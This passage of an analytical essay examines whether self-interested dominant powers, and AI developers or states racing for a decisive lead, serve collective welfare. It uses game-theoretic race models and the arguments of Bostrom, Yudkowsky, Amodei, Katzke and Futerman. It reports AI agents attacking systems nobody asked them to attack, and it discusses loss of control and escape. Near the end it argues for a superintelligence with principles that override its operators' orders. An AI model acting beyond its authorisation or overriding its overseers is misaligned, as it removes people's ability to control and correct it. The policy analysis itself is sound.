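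*Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI and argues that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to do so. But it overstates the danger when it says that most people in states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality.

### Would people really lose their influence?

One reply is that AI may make people's work more valuable. If it doubled what the ruler's subjects could produce, he would spend 100 on public goods instead of 25. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. Technology that reduced this share could therefore raise wages. This is good evidence that not every fall in labour's share is a loss for workers, but it is less reassuring if machines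 can eventually do almost everything people do more cheaply.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own capital. AI's owners would receive the income it generates, and governments could tax that income. The essay therefore expects power to end up with a few owners, executives and officials. It guesses that, if AI systems do what people want, a future in which all humans lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

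This is only partly reassuring for collective welfare, because those few people would be in the ruler's position. Everyone else would depend on their goodwill or on the state's willingness to protect small shareholders. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives on dividends has no wages to fall back on if she loses her shares.

The essay also argues that a gradual change would leave time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow things down. People form movements and fight back, and they may do so merely because they expect advanced AI to arrive. Jedlička thinks this expectation could cause some of the most serious upheaval.

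These replies make it less plausible that people would slowly lose influence without resisting. But they would have to act while governments still need their taxes and soldiers, and a gradual loss may not seem urgent until much of their influence is gone. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would notice in time.

### Dominant states

Like the stationary bandit, a powerful state may provide for others because it gains when they prosper. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabilising country would have kept its markets open to other countries' goods and lent to countries in crisis. Later writers developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the world economy is most open and stable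 when one state dominates it.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal raised two main objections in 1985. First, a state that can provide order can often make others contribute to it, and may take more from them than the order is worth. Weaker states may then be worse off than without a dominant power. Second, several large states may be able to provide order together.

Under the same formula, the decline of a dominant state could leave the world better off. A dominant state that receives half of the world's gains spends 25, which produces gains of 100. If its share falls to 30 per cent, it spends only 9 and the gains fall to 60. But if two other states also have 30 per cent each, the three have a combined stake of 90 per cent. Acting together, they would spend 81 and produce gains of 180.

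The difficulty is getting all three to pay. If they split the cost equally, each is left with 27. But if one drops out and the other two continue, they spend 36 between them, and the one that dropped out gets 36 without paying anything. Repeated games can solve this problem when states are patient and can see who has paid. Kindleberger's theory is stronger when those conditions don't hold. The historical evidence doesn't settle which case is more common, because there have been very few dominant states to compare.

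### Leaders who fear their own group

Olson's theory predicts that an insecure ruler will harm his group by taking what he can before he falls. Experiments on leadership suggest that insecurity also makes some leaders harm their groups for another reason. They may hold back able people who could replace them.

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments and found that leaders usually didn't put themselves before their group. But when the hierarchy was unstable, so that leaders could lose their position, those with a strong desire for dominance put keeping power ahead of the group's goals. They withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and prevented a capable member from influencing a task. Leaders with a weak desire for dominance did none of this.

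The more a leader enjoys being in charge, the more of the group's success that leader might sacrifice to stay there. Suppose a skilled deputy would bring the leader an extra 10 but might also take the leader's place. A leader who values the position at 200 does better without her if she raises the chance of losing it by more than 5 percentage points. For a leader who values it at 50, the limit is 20 points.

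The selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group. A skilled member is then useful against the rival, and dominance-seeking leaders may care more about beating outsiders than about staying ahead of their own members. The ruler who keeps the canals in repair to be richer than a foreign king has the same motive. Rivalry between teams also increased cooperation among some AI agents. But rivalry gives leaders a reason to prolong or invent a conflict.

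*On keeping your enemies close* (2012) found a subtler tactic in three further experiments. Dominance-seeking leaders with insecure positions chose to be near a group member who threatened their power, partly to keep watch on that person. An observer could easily mistake this closeness for trust. The leaders didn't seek to be near a neutral member, or near a threatening one when a rival group was present.

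Groups can also restrain leaders directly. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), a review of the research, describes how hunter-gatherers humiliated or ostracised people who tried to dominate them. This worked in small groups whose members depended heavily on one another, so even a strong individual couldn't risk being cast out.

### Monkeys that keep the peace

Among some animals, powerful individuals provide a service that the whole group uses. In a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, a few high-ranking males broke up fights between others. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, tested how much this mattered by temporarily removing three of these males and observing the others.

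Without these males, the remaining monkeys groomed, played and sat with fewer and less varied partners, and the group became less connected. Flack (2005) had also found more conflict and aggression when these males were away, and fewer reconciliations after fights. The males intervened only occasionally, so their presence seems to have made it safer for the others to mix.

According to Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*, no other monkey took over the policing, and removing a low-ranking monkey had no effect on the group's social network. The disturbance therefore probably didn't come simply from taking an animal away. The researchers kept the absences short because longer ones might have started a struggle for dominance.

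The experiment studied only one captive group. It shows that the group benefited from its powerful males, given that it had no other way of keeping the peace. It doesn't show that a group needs dominant members if it can police itself in some other way. Policing is probably easy for these males, perhaps because the others already agree on who would win a fight and so rarely resist. Like the stationary bandit, the males can therefore benefit the group without being generous.

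### Secure rulers who can still lose

A self-interested ruler will provide for others if he plans far ahead, expects to keep his position, depends on what his people produce, and faces consequences for mistreating them. These conditions can conflict. Secure tenure encourages a ruler to invest and removes his reason to fear capable subjects, but a ruler whom nobody can remove may also face no consequences for abusing them. A single agent that controlled the whole world would have the most secure position possible, but it would have no rival to give it a reason to value its subjects' skills.

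Lasting democracies partly avoid this conflict. Their leaders serve short terms, but courts and predictable elections outlast them. Owners can keep their property when a leader loses office, so people can make contracts and investments that run for decades.

Olson argues that such institutions arise when nobody is strong enough to become the next autocrat. After England's civil wars and the overthrow of James II, no group could defeat all the others. Each accepted a parliament that included its rivals, and wanted independent courts and a bill of rights to protect itself from them. The groups' leaders may have wanted power as much as any warlord, but sharing it was the best they could get. That reason for sharing would disappear if one group acquired an automated army that never refused an order and could defeat all the others.

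## Winning first in order to do good

A group with an unbeatable automated army would have what writers on AI call a decisive lead, an advantage so large that nobody else could resist it. Some people expect advanced AI to give somebody such a lead, and conclude that those who mean well should get there first. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will probably gain a decisive lead through AI.
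2. The well-meaning contender would use that lead better than its rivals would.
3. Seeking the lead does not cost more than it gains.
4. The winner will keep its promise to share what it has won.

If all four are true, seeking dominance in AI is compatible with collective welfare even after winning.

### The case for getting there first

Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. It could be a world government or an AI system, democratic or tyrannical. A good singleton could end arms races and other social dilemmas between states, because no rival would be left to exploit a state that cooperated. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first project to build an AI far more capable than people might be able to form a singleton, especially if the AI improved from human level within days or weeks. He favoured collaboration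 over a race, and proposed that developers build such an AI only for the benefit of all humanity.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that one careful developer protects nobody if a careless one builds a dangerous system a few months later. The careful developer would therefore have to do something that stops everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act. His example, in a 2022 essay, was using an AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant to illustrate how much power the task requires, and he doubted that anyone could build such a system safely. By 2023 he was calling for an international ban instead, with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary.

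Governments make a national version of the argument. According to the White House's July 2025 America's AI Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan mainly concerns the welfare of Americans, though it also proposes exporting American AI to allies. Company leaders have made similar claims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

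Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has developed the argument furthest. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei also argues that a lead gives a country time to be careful. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined the United States two years ahead of China and able to spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination, and would have no good options. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic added that democracies must lead in order to shape the rules and norms for AI.

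In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called on developers to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But he still wanted to stay ahead of China. According to Bauschard's summary of the essay in *The Race to What?* (2026), democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

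### Would anyone gain a decisive lead?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give a state a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. The state's military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene before it was complete. The state would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because it could not dominate a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

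AI that builds better AI could cause a sudden jump in capability, and Amodei reports that AI has started to do this. The effect on deterrence is less clear. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or enable defences that stop every missile, but they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others think spies would soon erase any advantage.

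Bauschard thinks a lead in AI matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other, for example by allowing cyberattacks that the other can't detect or repair. He also asks what a country would have to lead in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and hospitals, and the best model could be American in September and Chinese in October. A country with a better model would still need minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones.

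A decisive lead is therefore possible but hard to call likely. But fear of one may be enough to start a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Who counts as well-meaning?

Amodei argues that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous in two ways. Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid, and could lose control of their systems. If they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

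*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that a government may oppress its own people without threatening other countries. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. The first objection is weaker if everybody's welfare counts, because people in China would also suffer if AI entrenched their government's power. But an American victory might not prevent that suffering.

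Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat other countries' armies would also give the few people who control it power over everyone else at home. It could make a coup much easier, and a race would increase that risk because the winner would have developed the system quickly, in secret and without public input. A democracy that won the race might therefore not remain one.

The contenders also judge their own intentions. In a 2017 email later made public in a lawsuit, two of OpenAI's founders reminded Elon Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) They wanted to prevent such a dictatorship, but worried that the company structure Musk proposed would let him create one. OpenAI had added a contender to the race in order to make the field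 safer, and some of its former staff added another in 2021 when they founded Anthropic for similar reasons.

### What a race costs

Suppose two contenders can each develop AI cautiously or race. Each values winning at 100, its rival's victory at v, and a disaster at 0. If both are cautious or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. But if the winner raced, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

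| Value of a rival's victory (v) | Both cautious | Racing alone | Cautious alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 70 | 85 | 80 | 56 | 68 |
| 90 | 95 | 80 | 72 | 76 |

If both contenders are cautious, each expects (100 + v)/2. A contender that races alone expects 0.8 × 100, or 80. Mutual caution is therefore stable only if v is at least 60. At v = 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both contenders race and expect 48 each, though each would expect 60 if both were cautious.

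At v = 90, mutual caution is stable, but so is a race, because a contender whose rival races gets 76 by racing and 72 by holding back. The result depends on trust, since a contender does better to be cautious if it thinks there is at least a 21 per cent chance that the other will be too. At v = 70, that chance must be at least 71 per cent.

The 20 per cent risk and the prize are the same in every row, but the rows differ in how bad each contender thinks the other's victory would be. Claims that a rival's victory would be catastrophic can therefore help cause the race, even if the people making them want only to win it safely.

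One contender who fears a rival's victory is enough to make both race. Suppose the first contender values a victory by its rival at 20, and the second values one at 90. The first will race whatever the second does, so the second races too. They get 48 and 76, but would have had 60 and 95 if neither had raced.

Caring about rank can have the same effect as fear. Suppose the loser would get a payoff of 90 from sharing the winner's technology, but both contenders give rank a weight of β. Mutual caution stops being stable once β exceeds about 0.65. At β = 1, losing is worse than disaster, because disaster leaves the contenders level.

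Suppose a victory by the well-meaning contender is worth 60 to people in other countries and a victory by its rival is worth 30. They expect 45 if both contenders are cautious and 48 if only the well-meaning one races, so its racing helps them slightly. But if its racing makes the rival race too, they expect only 36. The argument for winning first depends heavily on how the rival responds.

### How to provoke a race

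Bauschard thinks China could respond violently to a large American lead if it believed it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could lead China to become the rival that Americans fear.

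The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a similar objection to pivotal acts in 2022. A company that plans to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives other companies and governments reason to fear it, hide their work from it and move faster. Staff who expect their employer to use force against the world may also find it harder to trust one another.

Critch accepted that the world might need a decisive change in how it handles AI, but denied that one company would have to make it. Developers could, for example, demonstrate a danger and persuade governments to regulate it, so that many institutions contribute and none has to seize control. Yudkowsky doubts that such methods would work quickly enough. The dispute is therefore largely about how much time governments would have and whether they would act on clear evidence.

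### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. Suppose the United States believes that developing superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that cares most about survival will then go ahead. But if each country could be confident that the other would hold back, neither would have to take these risks.

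They argue that a race adds three dangers:

- **War.** If superintelligence could disarm other countries, those countries would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project that large would be hard to hide. If its rivals can steal its work, they may keep up anyway.
- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A system strong enough to defeat armies would also do the most damage if it escaped control.
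- **Concentrated power at home.** Even a controlled system could destroy the democracy that built it.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to winning. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

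The argument's conclusion is built into its payoffs, which is a weakness. In the worked race at v = 20, a lone racer gets 80 and mutual caution only 60, so each side would do better to race even if it trusted the other to be cautious. The three dangers could change this by making racing riskier. Raising the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent would cut the lone racer's payoff to 60 and make mutual caution stable. So would making disaster as bad as winning is good (−100 instead of 0). A government that thinks the risk is smaller, or that its rival's victory is almost as bad as disaster, could accept the whole argument and still race.

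*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. It assumes that racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and varies the severity of the catastrophe, the leading state's head start, and the winner's advantage over the loser. When catastrophe seems bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When it seems less bad, both race, especially if they are almost level. In between, the result may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

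Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people see AI as increasingly dangerous. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. However, governments would have to agree to a pause, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### When a lead buys safety

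*Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, provides the best support for Amodei's idea of using a lead for safety. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which equals its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its speed is its skill minus its caution, and the fastest team wins. Enmity, e, is the share of a victory's value that a team loses if its rival wins, so v = 60 means e = 0.4.

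If one of two teams is more skilled by Δ, and both know this, the leader's caution in equilibrium is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4. The leader then chooses 0.5 and the trailing team 0.3. The trailing team could win by being slightly less cautious, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a payoff of 100, or an expected payoff of 30. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of 60, which is also an expected payoff of 30, so it has no reason to cut its caution further.

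If the leader doubles its lead to 0.4, it can be completely safe. This supports the case for export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei favours because they can lengthen a lead without making the leader hurry. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap.

But halving enmity to 0.2 would make the leader just as safe, and a policy that lengthens the lead may also increase enmity. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.7, the leader's caution would fall from 0.5 to about 0.43. Whether such controls reduce danger therefore depends on how much they increase enmity, which the model can't predict.

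Surprisingly, the model also implies that more information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as disaster (e = 1). If the teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, both choose a caution of 0.5. If they know both, the leader's caution equals its lead, which averages one third. This knowledge therefore raises the average risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams that learn they are almost level abandon nearly all caution.

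Inspections can still be useful despite this, because knowing that a rival is keeping an agreement makes it safer to keep it too, whereas knowing that a rival is close behind increases the risk of losing the lead by being cautious. Ideally, inspectors would reveal whether a country is complying without revealing how good its systems are.

### When rules against racing help

In 2019, The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race for AI supremacy and found that forbidding developers to race can reduce welfare as well as increase it. When somebody could win soon, developers who ignored safety tended to win and society was worse off, but regulation helped only within a certain range of risk. When the race would take longer, welfare was sometimes higher if developers took more risks.

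In the worked race, suppose v = 20 and racing also brings benefits sooner, making a victory reached that way worth 30 per cent more to both contenders. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, each gets about 62 if both race and 60 if both are cautious, so a rule forcing both to be cautious would leave them slightly worse off. Above a risk of about 23 per cent, both do better if both are cautious, but each still gains by racing alone, so the rule helps. Above about 54 per cent, neither gains by racing alone, and they could remain cautious without a rule if they trusted each other.

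This calculation includes only the contenders. If outsiders would suffer in a disaster but gain little from having AI sooner, including them makes a rule worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

### Slowing down while ahead

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, shared limits for companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

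*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing on the need to slow down and promising to admit evaluators too. Musk also responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Later that month, six AI companies and Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the voluntary accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

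These responses suggest that some contenders would prefer mutual caution to a race. But agreeing in public is easy, and it doesn't show what a company would do if a rival abandoned caution. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time some measures would gain. Requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own trial period of 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week delay of one large training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are uncertain forecasts from a model, but they suggest that a leader acting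 alone gains little time.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. If so, even a leader that used its whole lead for safety work would not have enough time. He would pause AI research now, try to negotiate with China, and resume only if those talks failed, going no faster than needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how long the safety work will take.

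Being ahead also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works best when the company is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy encourages a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

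### What could bind a winner?

A believable promise to share could remove much of the reason to race. In the earlier case, winning is worth 100 and a rival's victory 20. If both contenders promise that the winner will give the loser 25, winning is worth 75 and losing 45. Each then gets 60 under mutual caution, and a lone racer also gets 60 (0.8 × 75), so neither gains by abandoning caution. If they think a winner is only 50 per cent likely to keep the promise, the promised amount has to be 50. But once the race is over, the winner gains by breaking the promise.

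The case for getting there first is in tension with the promise to share afterward. If contenders could reliably bind themselves to share, each would have less reason to fear a rival's victory or to insist on its own. Anyone who believes such promises work should try to exchange them before racing.

Bostrom argued that contenders should commit to sharing while nobody knows who will win, because the agreement then insures each of them against losing. If two contenders with even odds agree that the winner will pay the loser 25, neither loses anything on average, since each is as likely to receive the money as to pay it. A contender with a 90 per cent chance of winning would lose 20 on average by signing. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a different early commitment, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, though OpenAI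 would decide whether the project qualified.

Contenders could also share control from the start. For example, countries in a joint project could each need the others' approval to run the system. This binds a winner better than a promise of money, because nobody has to give up power after gaining it. However, the members could still act together against everyone else, and each would have to trust that no other member had a secret project.

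Verification can help with that. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to detect than most uses of AI because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Inspections often fail when they reveal military secrets, but countries could limit this by training new systems in separate data centres from those that serve the military. Katzke and Futerman add that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project much easier to hide.

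Knowing that somebody has broken an agreement doesn't stop them, though. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The White House accord has no such penalties behind it because it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

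Outsiders have leverage over a leader as long as it needs something from them. American companies rely on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and a nuclear-armed rival can still retaliate. But a decisive lead would remove these restraints almost by definition. An AI that could neutralise nuclear weapons would end deterrence, and one that could build its own chip factories would end dependence on suppliers.

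A pivotal act can require lasting power, even though the act itself takes overwhelming power only once. If an AI destroyed every GPU, for example, people could build more, so somebody would need enough power to keep watching and stop them.

The remaining possibility is to build the limits into the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Such a system could carry out a sharing agreement even if its owner changed his mind. Other countries would first have to confirm that the limits were real and the owner could not remove them. An owner who accepted those terms would be ahead but would no longer have a decisive lead, because others could count on the system to refuse him.
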